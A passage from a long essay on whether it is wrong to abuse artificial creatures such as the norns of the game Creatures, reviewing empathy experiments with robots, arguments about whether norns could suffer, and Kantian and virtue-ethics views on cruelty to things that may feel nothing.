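A norn cries out when a player slaps it, but the Microbug and the Hexbug make no sound of pain. An informal test with a Furby suggests that sounds matter. Freedom Baird, who had studied at the MIT Media Lab, proposed asking people to hold a Barbie doll, a Furby and a small live rodent upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. The radio program *Radiolab* tried this with a few children in 2011. The children held the doll for several minutes, the rodent for only seconds, and the Furby, which whimpers and says "Me scared" when upside down, for about a minute.

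This was a radio demonstration with an interviewer and a handful of children, and it did not control the order of events or what the children expected. It measured hesitation loosely, as unwillingness to continue. A child might also turn a Furby upright because the noise is annoying, or to see whether it stops.

Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested how a robot's sounds affect people's willingness to mistreat it. She had people choose between doing a boring task and giving a robot a good shake. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. Wieringa also found that people feel guiltier about treating a robot badly if it can simulate emotional pain, as heise online's *Study* reports.

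People did a boring task to avoid shaking the robot, which makes this a stronger measure than a pause of a few seconds. They may still have been avoiding the noise more than the cruelty. A robot that made an equally unpleasant sound unlike crying would be a good comparison.

### What AIBO owners wrote

Few people smash a robot they have bought and named. In *Hardware companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) studied how owners of the robot dog AIBO wrote about their pets without prompting from researchers. They collected 6,438 posts from online AIBO forums and sorted the statements into categories.

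In 60 percent of cases, people wrote of AIBO as having mental states, such as feelings or intentions. They also wrote of it as a technology (75 percent), as a social companion (59 percent) and as lifelike (49 percent). One owner was fascinated by the technology at first but came to consider the robot part of the family, writing "he's more of a person to me".

Moral standing was much rarer. It appeared in only 12 percent of cases, according to Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. This category was broad and included saying that AIBO had rights, deserved respect or care, or could be to blame for something. Fewer than 10 percent of owners indicated that it had rights or could be blamed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*

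The posts do not quite show that most owners thought AIBO had feelings but did not matter morally. People on a forum write about what interests them, and few dog owners write that their dog has moral standing, though most presumably think it does. Friedman and colleagues counted how often the subject came up, which is only an indirect measure of moral judgment. Kahn and colleagues also describe some of the percentages as shares of members and others as shares of posts, which could make a large difference if a few enthusiasts wrote most of the posts.

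Kahn and colleagues describe an interview study by Melson in which 76 percent of children gave answers that counted as granting moral standing to AIBO, a robot dog that cost about $1,500. The figure for a living dog was 86 percent. But two of the five questions were whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage and whether it was OK to destroy it. Kahn and colleagues point out that a child might object to destroying an expensive computer because it would be wasteful.

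### A robot in a closet

Kahn and colleagues designed an experiment to get around this problem. Ninety children, aged 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a researcher was secretly controlling. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet. The robot protested that this was unfair and said it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

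In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent and had feelings. They thought that it deserved fair treatment and that people should not harm it psychologically, but also that people could buy and sell it and did not need to pay it for its work or let it vote. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see Robovie as a mental, social and moral being.

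These are moral judgments, and the researchers asked about them more carefully than Melson had. They asked each child the same questions about putting a person or a broom in a closet, and asked for reasons as well as answers. A child who objects because Robovie was scared is concerned about the robot's feelings rather than its price. But Robovie could hold a conversation and argue for itself, with a human operator's help, so children who object to putting it in a closet might feel quite differently about a Hexbug, or about a norn that knows a few dozen words.

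Adults may also condemn cruelty to robots. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 video clips of abuse at different levels of violence, with either a human or a robot as the victim. People did not rate the abuse of a robot as significantly more acceptable than the same abuse of a human. This doesn't show that people think the two are equally bad, because the study may have missed a difference. Participants may also have been judging the abuser's character, which would make the victim less important.

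### Emotion, complexity and bodies

The experiments so far each tested one or two features of a machine. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared eleven at once. It used a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several ways. Researchers can work out from these choices how much each feature matters.

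Ladak and colleagues showed 1,163 people in the United States descriptions of two artificial beings side by side and asked which one it would be more wrong to harm. Each person made 13 of these choices, and the descriptions listed seven of the eleven features each time. For example, one being might express emotions "to a great extent" but have no physical body, while the other might have a human-like body but express no emotions.

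The effect of a feature is the difference it makes to how often people choose a being, averaged over the other features. If people chose beings with a feature 60 percent of the time and beings without it 40 percent of the time, the effect would be 20 percentage points. These are the main results:

| Feature | Comparison | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | To a great extent, against not at all | +23.7 |
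| Expresses emotions | To a great extent, against not at all | +22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | To a great extent, against not at all | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent, against not at all | +17.6 |
| Human-like body | Against no physical body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | To a great extent, against not at all | +12.2 |
| Uses human language | To a great extent, against not at all | +11.3 |
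| Acts autonomously | To a great extent, against not at all | +10.6 |
| Has a complex program | To a great extent, against not at all | +9.1 |
| Intelligence | To a great extent, against somewhat | +8.4 |
| Robot-like body | Against no physical body | +6.6 |
| Made for entertainment | Against made for companionship | −11.5 |

This study measures moral judgment, with a much larger sample than any of the hammer studies. Nobody had to break anything, so concern for property is less of a problem. In a follow-up with 20 people, participants usually took "harm" to include both physical and psychological damage, and almost half said they had picked beings that seemed more human.

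The main weakness is that people read only a few words about imaginary beings, so their choices may not predict what they would do to real ones. They also had to choose one of the two beings every time, even if they thought that harming a machine is never wrong. The results therefore show which machines people rank higher, but not how wrong they think it is to harm any of them.

Emotion had one of the largest effects, which fits Wieringa's finding that people stopped shaking a robot once it made pitiful sounds. A machine's attempts to avoid damage mattered only about half as much, even though fleeing from a blow is some of the best evidence that the blow hurts an animal. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as threatening and care most about machines that seem well-disposed toward them, which would explain why cooperation and moral judgment rank so high. They did not test this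 explanation, and it seems less likely to apply to a toy dinosaur than to a powerful AI.

Complexity mattered less than most of the other features. Ladak and colleagues also describe research by Lee in which people gave robots more moral consideration when told the robots could feel, but not when told they could think and reflect. If people react to digital pets in the same way, they may sympathize with a norn more because it cries than because it has a thousand neurons. But participants read the vague word "complex" in a table, and may not have known what a complex program would let a being do. Watching a robot behave intelligently did affect people in a study by Bartneck and colleagues.

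A human-like body added 15.9 points, more than twice as much as a robot-like one. The Pleo, the Microbug, the Hexbug and the Furby all had bodies that a person could touch or break, which matters when applying any of these experiments to norns. Seo and colleagues (2015) tested the difference directly by having something bad happen to either a physical robot or a simulated one, and concluded that people may empathize more with the physical robot. Darling and colleagues cite the study as finding the opposite, apparently by mistake.

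People can be upset about harming something that exists only as software. Darling and colleagues describe Slater's version of Milgram's experiment, in which participants gave shocks to a virtual character and reacted as if it were a real person. Ladak and colleagues mention users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app. The virtual character looked human and Replika can hold a conversation, so neither is much like a norn.

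Ladak and colleagues didn't describe any animal bodies, but they report that *I saw it on YouTube*, by Küster and colleagues, found that people thought it worse to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-shaped one. A norn is harder to classify. It has no physical body, but it has fur, a face and a bottom that players can slap, which someone who reads "no physical body" in a survey probably doesn't picture.

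## Could a norn suffer?

A norn very probably could not suffer, although nobody can prove it. Its chemistry included a number for pain, and it learned to avoid actions that raised the number, but this does not show that it felt anything.

Players mostly argued about whether norns were alive, which is a different question from whether norns could feel anything or had any moral status. Steve Grand, for example, thought his norns were alive but not conscious. One blogger thought they were alive and suffered, but that it was fine to torture them.

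### Is a norn alive?

In a 1997 newsgroup post preserved in *are they alive*, probably written before AntiNorn opened his site, Grand said he had wanted norns to be truly alive, "or as near to it as I could get". He asked players for a straw poll on whether norns were alive, whether any software could be, and what "alive" meant, but he did not ask whether norns could feel.

Grand and colleagues had been more careful in their technical paper. They thought someone could plausibly argue that norns were "strong" artificial life, meaning living things rather than models of them, because norns sustained themselves and reproduced. But they declined to make the claim, since philosophers disagree about what life requires.

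Toby Simpson, the game's producer, said in *I bred a monster on my computer* (Moreton, 1996) that norns had enough of the properties of life to count as alive and lacked only a physical presence. He said that if people call bacteria alive, there is an argument for calling norns alive too.

By 2000 Grand had also become bolder, telling New Scientist that any self-reproducing or metabolic system could count as alive, and that norns were both. In his book *Creation*, quoted in Salon's *The emotional machine* (2002), he called the game "probably the closest thing there has been to a new form of life" in four billion years. He told Salon that his working definition of life was any system that persists by adapting, though he admitted this left out most of the richness of being alive. In the same interview he described his creatures as "not very alive".

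Both of Grand's definitions are broad. A computer virus reproduces itself, and a company can persist by adapting its products. Grand might have accepted these examples, because he believed that how things are arranged matters more than what they are made of. But if a company can be alive, knowing that something is alive doesn't help us much in deciding how to treat it.

A stricter definition of life would not help much either. Grand's own examples of living things include a cherry tree, a mushroom and a bacterium. Pruning a cherry tree is not torture, and people routinely kill bacteria with mouthwash. If norns were alive only in the way that bacteria are, they would need no protection from AntiNorn. Even if every player on the newsgroup had agreed that norns were alive, they would still have had to work out whether slapping a norn hurt it.

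### Does torture need a victim?

Mackie argues that AntiNorn relied on the idea he seemed to be attacking. By abusing norns, he denied that they had anything like animal rights. But torturing something makes no sense unless someone regards it as alive or at least lifelike, so he too was treating norns as more than objects. His opponents had the opposite problem, because if norns were alive enough to be tortured, they presumably deserved rights that would protect them. The names Tortured Norns and Equal Rights For Norns both imply that norns can be victims.

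Mackie is more interested in how people came to talk as if norns were alive than in deciding whether they are. That is sensible, because how people talk is weak evidence about norns. People also talk about killing a program or torturing a violin. Players on both sides could all have been pretending, like an audience watching an actor scream on a rack.

The puzzle is also more about sentience than life. A cherry tree is alive but cannot be tortured, because it presumably feels nothing. If norns feel nothing either, AntiNorn was only acting out torture, however seriously other players took it.

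### Pain without trauma

In 2011 a blogger at Abnormal Diversity accepted that norns suffer and defended torturing them anyway. The blogger, who liked to run experiments on norns, had come to *Creatures* after the AntiNorn dispute was over. *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* counts norns as alive because they inherit variations, have to eat and can die. It then argues as follows:

1. Torture is wrong because it causes suffering, and most of the suffering comes from the psychological trauma that follows.
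2. Trauma depends heavily on classical conditioning.
3. Norns are incapable of classical conditioning.
4. A tortured norn is therefore fine once it has calmed down, so it is fine to torture norns.

In classical conditioning, a signal comes to trigger a reaction after repeatedly occurring with something that triggers it naturally. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell that always rang before they were fed. In the same way, a man who was beaten in a cellar may later feel terror at the smell of damp. Norns learn by operant conditioning, in which reward makes an action more frequent and punishment makes it less so. The blogger points out that this reverses the pattern in nature, where some animals have only classical conditioning but none have only operant conditioning.

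The blogger thinks the other parts of trauma require even more complex minds. To learn that it is helpless, an animal would have to keep track of what it has already tried. To stop believing that the world is fair, it would need some general idea of the world.

The published design mostly supports the claim about conditioning. Grand and colleagues describe no way for a norn to learn to fear an object on sight. Norns do generalize what they learn to new objects, but this makes them reluctant to act, not afraid.

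Simpson's experience seems to suggest otherwise. He told Moreton that norns slapped too often "get paranoid, stop learning, become frightened, run away from the hand". Ordinary punishment could explain why they ran from the hand, and they may only have looked frightened to Simpson. A player could test this by slapping a norn repeatedly, waiting until its fear gauge returned to normal, and then bringing back the hand without slapping. If the slapped norn's fear rose and an unslapped norn's did not, the slapped norn would have learned to be afraid.

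A norn's genes can make a neuron release a chemical, so a breeder could try to build a group of neurons that learns which objects came before pain and releases the fear chemical when it detects them again. The blogger's claim is therefore probably true of the standard norns of 1996, but may not be true of every norn that players could breed.

However, a norn could be distressed for a long time without any conditioned fear. The blogger concedes that torture may leave a norn with odd habits, but maintains that it feels no worse afterwards than a norn raised kindly. If the beatings have weakened a norn's habit of eating, though, its hunger will stay high for hours after the last slap. If a high level of pain feels bad to a norn, a high level of hunger presumably does too. Slave's poisoning and drinking problem also persisted in every new home.

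It is even harder to see why brief suffering should not count. The blogger says that torture with no long-term effects would be "much less problematic", but then concludes that it is fine, which does not follow. If a surgeon operated on someone without an anesthetic and then gave them a drug that erased the memory and prevented any trauma, the patient would still have a serious complaint. Tormenting a calf on its way to slaughter is cruel even though the calf has no time to develop trauma.

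The blogger also points out that norns often suffer briefly, such as when they eat something rotten or don't eat when hungry. Dogs and children do too, but that does not make it acceptable to hurt them for fun. A slap that teaches a norn to avoid a poisonous plant may save it from something worse, but AntiNorn's slaps did his norns no good.

Torture also need not be brief relative to a norn's lifespan. At the rate estimated earlier, pain fades in about 40 seconds, so one slap every 40 seconds, or 900 over a ten-hour life, would keep some pain in a norn's chemistry almost from hatching to death.

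So if norns felt pain, as the blogger believed, AntiNorn probably wronged them. A better defense of AntiNorn would be that the norns felt nothing.

### A grain of sand

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and software, thinks game characters may matter very slightly. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he argues that they differ from animals in degree, not in kind.

Tomasik first answers the objection that game characters are not real. People are made of particles that feel nothing individually, and a game character is also a pattern in physical matter, in this case the circuits of a computer. Nothing inside the machine is shaped like a wall in the game, but something physical does stop the character from walking through it. He concludes that a character's brain is as real as ours, although vastly simpler.

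He also thinks that sentience comes in degrees. If human sentience is a boulder, he writes, a present-day game character's might be a grain of sand. He would give the most weight to programs that learn by reinforcement, represent their experiences as good or bad, and broadcast this information so that it unifies different parts of the brain. He might give a little weight to simpler features, such as pursuing a goal or having hit points, the number in many games that falls when a character is hurt.

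Norns do well by these standards. Tomasik is thankful that most game characters cannot learn by reinforcement, but norns could in 1996. Their drives and the chemicals Reward and Punishment represent whether things are getting better or worse. Norns broadcast this information only in a limited way, because Punishment can reach many connections at once but does not indicate what went wrong. Still, a norn is far more sophisticated than a Goomba in *Super Mario Bros.*, which walks in one direction until it bumps into something and turns around.

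Some critics have told Tomasik that game characters cannot be conscious because they do not monitor themselves in any sophisticated way. He replies with a list by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who divides emotion into five components, only one of which is monitoring. Tomasik compares caring only about that one to deciding that a manager matters and the workers do not. A slapped norn has something corresponding to each component:

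| Component of emotion | What a slapped norn has |
|---|---|
| Evaluating what happened | Chemicals that register the slap as making a drive worse |
| Regulating the body | Simulated chemicals that rise, react and fade |
| Preparing to act | Connections that make some actions more likely than others |
| Expressing the reaction | A yelp and a reproachful stare |
| Monitoring its own state | Neurons for the level of each drive, but no known way to reflect on them |

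A norn has a simple version of most things on a psychologist's list, but this is weaker evidence that it can suffer than it looks, because Grand and his colleagues modeled norns on animals. Tomasik's comparison with a company assumes what he needs to show. Workers matter because each is a person who can already feel, but nobody knows whether the unmonitored parts of a brain feel anything. Tomasik says he has no settled opinion about how much monitoring matters.

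### Millions of norns

Tomasik's view has odd consequences when there are a great many norns. There may have been three to six million by October 1998. Suppose, with an invented number, that a norn's pain matters one millionth as much as a dog's. AntiNorn could then torture a dozen norns and do almost no harm. But if every owner slapped each of their norns once, as the manual encouraged, the total harm would equal that of slapping three to six dogs, which is far more than AntiNorn would have done.

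Tomasik observes that if we care about goal-directed behavior, we may have to care slightly about search engines, the programs that plan database searches, and even corporations. He wants readers to understand this implication before they accept the view. A less sympathetic reader could conclude that any theory that gives a search engine a moral claim on us is mistaken.

That conclusion is hasty, because a tiny moral weight would hardly ever change what anyone should do. Tomasik's view does give AntiNorn a small reason to stop. The more serious problem is that nobody knows how to measure the weight, and so how strong that reason is. If a norn's pain matters a billionth as much as a dog's instead of a millionth, slapping every norn in the world is a thousand times less bad, and we couldn't learn which number is closer by studying a norn's design.

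### A number called "pain"

Calling a number pain does not make it pain, but Tomasik's argument does not depend on the name. If CyberLife had named the chemical "Warmth", it would still have risen when a norn was hurt and affected the norn's behavior in the same way. The disagreement is about whether having these causes and effects is enough to make something pain.

Two chemicals, Pain and Punishment, share the role of pain in a norn, and either can rise without the other. If a slap does hurt a norn, it is unclear which chemical is responsible. Very simple devices can also do part of what pain does. A thermostat acts to reduce the difference between a room's temperature and the set temperature, and few people think it feels cold. A norn has many more drives and can learn, but its learning consists of adjusting the weights on its connections.

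Another reply is that a simulation is not the real thing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. In foggygoofball's thread *Soon the time will be right!*, a forum member quotes Grand's answer to this from *Creation*. Grand agrees that simulated nerve cells are not real nerve cells. But if someone builds a brain out of them and the brain thinks, he writes, "its thoughts will be real thoughts".

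Grand is right about some things. A simulated calculator does real arithmetic, although a simulated cloud produces no real rain. It is unclear whether pain is more like arithmetic or rain, and Grand's passage does not help to decide, because it assumes from the start that the simulated brain thinks.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness depends on being a living organism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he questions the common assumption that the right computation would be enough. If he is correct, only a living thing could suffer, though many living things feel nothing, and the players' arguments about whether norns were alive were more relevant than they seemed.

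A norn has a simulated metabolism. It turns starch into glucose, stores some of it as glycogen, and breaks the rest down into carbon dioxide, water and energy. But an animal uses its energy to build and repair its body, which starts to decay when the energy runs out, while a norn's energy is just another number. The computer runs on electricity whether the norn is well fed or starving, and an exported norn can sit on a disk for years without eating. Grand and colleagues acknowledged that digital organisms do not need a metabolism.

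None of this proves that norns felt nothing. Seth himself thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as a system becomes more like a brain or a living thing, and norns were more like both than most software is. Grand is impatient with scientists who look for consciousness in a special physical phenomenon. In another of foggygoofball's threads, he called this "vitalism", the old belief that living things contain some extra force. But he was thinking of theories based on electromagnetism or quantum mechanics, and the accusation is less fair to a theory about how organisms keep themselves alive.

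Grand had a different reason for thinking that norns were not conscious. He told Salon that they lacked imagination, since they could not think ahead, build models in their heads or wonder what it was like to be someone else. This is a good reason to doubt that a norn could dread the next slap, but not to doubt that the slap hurt. A newborn baby presumably cannot do most of these things either, and an injection still hurts it. Grand also conceded that many natural living things are probably not conscious.

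According to The Magnet, the biologist Richard Dawkins called norns "enchanting, irresistible, quasi-conscious little pets" after playing the game. He was praising a product, and he did not say what he meant by "quasi-conscious".

### Would a norn pass the tests for animals?

To judge whether an animal feels pain, biologists look for more than a reflex. They may check whether it guards a wound, accepts some harm to get something it needs, or changes its behavior after a bad experience. Some biologists who once thought insect brains were too small for consciousness have changed their minds, partly because insects can learn complex new behaviors from rewards and punishments.

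A norn would pass some of these tests. It learns from punishment, and it can weigh hunger against pain, because both affect which action it chooses. But passing is weaker evidence of suffering in a norn than in a crab. Nobody designed the crab to win our sympathy, and it shares distant ancestors with us, so similar behavior may well have a similar cause. The developers gave norns their yelp, and Grand told Salon that he deliberately made it easy for people to anthropomorphize his creatures and care about them.

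Researchers who study machines therefore pay more attention to what happens inside them. An interviewee in Asterisk's *Are AIs People?* explains that people are conscious of some things and not others, so scientists can compare what the brain does in each case and ask what makes the difference. They can then look for the same kind of processing in a machine. According to global workspace theory, one of the best-known results of this approach, people become conscious of information when many specialized parts of the brain can use it at once.

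Norns have a small part of a global workspace, since objects compete for their attention. But the signals flow mostly in one direction, through the concept cells to the action cells. Grand and colleagues write that the concept cells hold memories of events, but each memory is only a combination of features that makes a cell fire, and they describe no planning system that could use it. This poor match with a global workspace is one of the better reasons for thinking that a norn felt nothing.

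### Naming the difference

Someone who cares about animals but not about norns should be able to explain why. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. They think only psychological and social differences are directly relevant, so a silicon body would matter only if it affected how a being thinks, feels or relates to others.

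Schwitzgebel and Garza use this principle to defend rights for possible AIs with minds like ours. A norn's mind is far less like ours, but they mention that the argument also works with mammals in place of humans, so it is fair to compare a norn with a mouse. A mouse can learn to fear the place where something hurt it, which the standard norn apparently cannot do. A mouse can also remember where it found food and go back for it, while the 1996 norn mostly responds to whatever it is looking at.

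It is harder to say why a norn should matter less than the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, fewer than a third as many as a norn. Someone who worries about worms but not norns cannot justify the difference by brain size. They could say that the worm feels something and the norn does not. Schwitzgebel and Garza would accept that as a relevant difference, but would presumably ask for a reason to believe it. Seth's theory could provide one, since the worm is a living organism. Nearly everyone is unconcerned about worms, and they can ignore norns too without being inconsistent.

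Schwitzgebel and Garza also consider beings that can be copied. They think that if someone splits into five nearly identical people and one dies ten minutes later, this is less tragic than the death of a person who never split. Slave's death might matter less for the same reason, since copies of her lived on in other people's computers. But if norns could suffer, the copies would not make her pain matter less, because AntiNorn would still hurt each copy he slapped.

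### Grand's new creatures

Grand is still trying to build artificial animals, and now wants them to have the imagination that norns lacked. In 2011 he raised more than $50,000 on Kickstarter for Grandroids, a project that promised "genuine artificial life", according to How We Get To Next's *The Brain in the Machine*. It has since become Phantasia, an unfinished simulation of four-legged creatures in a nature reserve near an imaginary English village.

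On the project's home page, *Φαντασία*, Grand writes that he wants to find out how creatures develop "simple intentions, feelings, hopes, and dreams". He also insists that norns were not fake. He wanted people to feel that they could legitimately care about norns, which meant that he should not lie to those people. The chemistry was not fake, because it really did drive the norns' behavior. But Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend designing AIs so that people's reactions to them reflect their real moral status, and if Grand was right that norns were not conscious, their huge eyes and reproachful stares encouraged people to react as if they were.

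Phantasia's creatures are designed to have more elaborate feelings. In *Chemistry in Phantasians*, foggygoofball lists a chemical for a drive that runs from pain to pleasure, and another that stands for fear when it is very low and anger when it is very high. Grand comments in the thread that fear and anger are both "bad states" and that the creatures try to stay in the middle, though he doubts that anger is the opposite of fear. As with norns, naming a chemical after a feeling does not show that the creature feels it. The creatures' skin also detects pain, and repeated blows over a short time affect it less and less, as Grand explains in a lesson on organs on the Phantasia site.

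More importantly, these creatures can now attend to one object while looking at another. Grand says that a creature may glance at nearby things while thinking about something far away that it remembers seeing. In *Soon the time will be right!*, foggygoofball, who has spent months studying the code, speculates that a creature repeatedly traumatized near something like a carrot could then run in terror whenever it saw another. Nobody in the thread reports seeing this. If this did happen, the Abnormal Diversity blogger's defense of torture would not apply, because the creature would have learned to be afraid.

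Grand has been cautious about whether his new creatures are conscious, and in a lesson on the Phantasia site about their brains, he put off discussing consciousness. In 2002 he told Salon that if machines had feelings, people would have to give them the same rights as other living things, but that nobody had yet worked out what those rights should be, even for cows and children.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued that researchers should immediately stop making artificially intelligent robots because they might increase the amount of suffering in the world, How We Get To Next reported. Grand dismissed such warnings, saying that the AI of the time would never lead to sentient beings. He may have been right about other people's AI, but he was trying to make animals with feelings, which is what Metzinger was worried about.

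## Can it be wrong to abuse a creature that feels nothing?

If norns feel nothing, AntiNorn never hurt one. He could still have done wrong if torturing norns made him crueler, expressed a cruel attitude, violated a relationship between people and norns, or harmed other players. Philosophers have mostly developed these arguments for animals, robots and ordinary video games, and some apply to norns better than others.

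### Kant's dog

Immanuel Kant thought that people have no duties to animals but should be kind to them anyway. He praised the philosopher Leibniz for putting a tiny worm back on its leaf after studying it. In his lectures on ethics, Kant described a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant thought the man does not wrong the dog, but damages the humane feelings he needs in dealing with people. Philosophers call the duty to treat the dog kindly an indirect duty, because the man owes it to other people and not to the dog.

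Kant's argument about the owner's character works better for norns than for dogs. The usual objection to it is that a dog's pain matters to the dog, whatever its effect on the owner. That objection doesn't apply to a norn that feels nothing.

Kate Darling, who later ran the Hexbug experiment, applied Kant's reasoning to robots in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). She observed that parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly to protect an expensive toy and partly because the child might go on to kick a cat or another child. On this view, society could have a reason to protect lifelike robots even if they feel nothing.

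A minority of *Creatures* players had the same worry about norns. According to the Creatures Wiki, they saw norn torture as a substitute for animal abuse and feared that it would harden players and make them more likely to hurt living animals. They pointed to statistics suggesting that violent criminals often start by abusing animals.

Those statistics don't show that torturing norns makes people worse. Even if most violent criminals once tormented animals, most people who torment norns might never hurt anything else. Someone who is already cruel might also enjoy hurting both norns and living things. To find out, researchers would have to compare norn torturers with otherwise similar players over several years, which nobody is known to have done.

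### Violent games

*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships...* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples of violent-game players followed over time, about 21,000 young people in total. The overall correlation between playing these games and later aggressive behavior was 0.059, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about a third of one percent of the differences in aggression between people.

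In the studies that followed more good research practices, the correlation was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Longer studies did not find larger effects, although the effects should grow over time if games gradually harden their players. The researchers' expectations may also have mattered. Studies that cited no evidence against their own hypothesis reported an average correlation of 0.114, compared with 0.032 for the others.

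Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.10 as too small to matter in practice. They admit that this cutoff is debatable. One reviewer of their paper argued for about 0.04, which would make the overall result count as meaningful, and another argued for about 0.2.

Researchers still disagree about whether violent games make players more aggressive. Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) found that time playing two online shooters had no measurable effect on aggressive feelings. But *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects...* cites a large meta-analysis by Anderson and colleagues, who concluded that violent games are a cause of aggression and reduce empathy. When Lacko and colleagues reported no significant effect in 2024, critics responded with *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*,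 which lists six major concerns about the study. Even researchers who believe there is an effect generally accept that it is not large.

This evidence makes it unlikely that slapping norns turned many players into dangerous people. But it applies only loosely to AntiNorn's case. Drummond and colleagues studied aggression in young people, while AntiNorn was in his late twenties, and the worried players were thinking of cruelty to animals. Kant feared that people would lose their sympathy, which could happen without making them violent. A norn depends on its player and cries when slapped, unlike most enemies in a shooter. An average over thousands of players could also hide an effect on a few.

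Some players defend virtual cruelty as a harmless outlet. *Making Right(s) Decision* (Kim, 2005) reports that players of *The Sims*, a game about simulated people, called killing their characters one of the "great stress relievers". But an American Psychological Association task force found no sign that violent games reduce any kind of aggression. Players may feel less aggressive afterwards simply because they are in a better mood.

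Kindness to norns did not reliably make people kinder to one another either. The player who threatened to chain AntiNorn to a wall was defending "innocent defenseless norns".

### What a slap expresses

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks cruelty to a robot can be wrong even if it changes nobody's later behavior. In *Virtue and Vice in Our Relationships with Robots* (2021), he argues that tormenting a robot can show a vice. He doesn't think kindness to a robot shows a matching virtue, because a virtuous person also has to understand what they are dealing with. If he is right, AntiNorn's treatment of Slave could be cruel, but the players who nursed her would deserve no credit for compassion.

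This view can explain why the manual's slap differs from AntiNorn's, even if both have the same effect on the norn's chemistry. An owner who slaps a norn for eating a poisonous plant wants it to live longer, while someone who slaps it for fun enjoys its apparent pain.

It is hard to know what AntiNorn enjoyed. He liked playing the villain as well as torturing norns, and he found most of the hate mail "just plain funny", according to The Magnet. Enjoying the role of villain would not by itself make him cruel, just as an actor is not cruel for loving to play torturers. If he mainly enjoyed the outrage, his site expressed an attitude toward other players more than toward norns.

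*Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, a philosophical paper on video games, raises a more basic objection. A kind person notices what a situation requires and responds to it. If a virtual victim feels nothing, it is not obvious that the situation requires anything, so a kind person could perhaps beat a norn without failing to be kind. Sparrow's defenders could answer that the problem is the pleasure, because a player who enjoys torturing a norn as torture has to imagine its pain and like the idea.

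The philosopher Matthew McCormick, whose work the same paper discusses, makes a related argument based on Aristotle. He thinks that people who simulate terrible acts harm themselves by cultivating a bad character, which takes them further from a flourishing life. But someone who falls short of a perfect character has not obviously violated a duty, even to themselves. McCormick would need to show that the damage is serious, and it isn't enough to point out that the player will want to simulate such acts again.

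Thomas Pogge answered a question on the website AskPhilosophers about punching lifelike dolls and harming game characters. Pogge (2011) saw no moral reason to help or protect such things, since they have no interests. His reason not to "hurt" them was that each of us presumably has better things to do to improve ourselves or the world. This is an objection to wasting time rather than to cruelty, so it applies as much to a player who spends the evening tickling norns or writing their epitaphs as to AntiNorn.

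### Slapping norns and shooting soldiers

Many of AntiNorn's critics had presumably killed hundreds of enemies in other games without feeling guilty. In *Are games about torture evil?*, the game designer Raph Koster tried to explain this difference in general terms. He argued that players who kill enemies soon stop paying attention to the story, including the killing, and concentrate on the odds and the rewards.

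Koster thought that a game about torturing a prisoner for information would work differently. The player pushes harder if the prisoner says nothing, and has little reason to stop if the prisoner talks, because the player cannot tell whether the answer is true. The only dependable reward is the victim's visible reaction, and the player learns to be as cruel as possible as quickly as possible.

Part of this also applies to *Creatures*, though it is not an interrogation game. An ordinary slap serves a purpose within the game by teaching the norn something. A player who slaps at random gives up that purpose and gets only the yelp. Looking past the story doesn't help as much either, because behind the yelp is a model of an animal learning from pain, while a soldier in a simple shooter may be little more than a count of hit points.

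One of Koster's readers gave the simpler explanation that most enemies in games are trying to kill the player and do not appear to suffer, while a torture victim is helpless and obviously suffering. This fits the pride that one *Creatures* player took in beating a grendel to protect the norns, although grendels have much the same kind of brain and chemistry as norns. But another commenter pointed out that many gamers have no problem with murdering innocent bystanders in *Grand Theft Auto*.

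*Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* offers a less comfortable answer, which is that shooting the soldiers is wrong too. Its philosopher argues that simulating a wrong is always "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is some moral reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. To simulate a wrong is to direct a character to do something that would be wrong outside the simulation. The argument goes through a series of cases:

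1. A brilliant programmer at your school makes detailed virtual models of you and your classmates and simulates doing terrible things to them. He has wronged you, even if you never find out.
2. He swaps programs with a friend, so that each of them abuses models of people he does not know. This still seems wrong.
3. He models imaginary members of real groups, such as homeless people or children. This seems disrespectful to the real members of those groups.
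4. Humanity is also such a group, and so are all beings that can suffer. Simulating wrongs against imaginary members therefore shows disrespect to the real ones.

A norn belongs in the last case because it is an imaginary animal that represents real ones. AntiNorn's beatings would then be disrespectful to dogs and cats, even if the norns felt nothing. Visitors who only looked at his pictures would not have done the same wrong, because they did not direct any of the abuse.

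Players' behavior gives some support to the first case. Kim quotes one *Sims* player who suggested making a character like "Britney" just to kill her, and another who refused to kill characters that represented family members or close friends because "that would just be wrong". Both players treated harming a likeness as expressing something about a real person.

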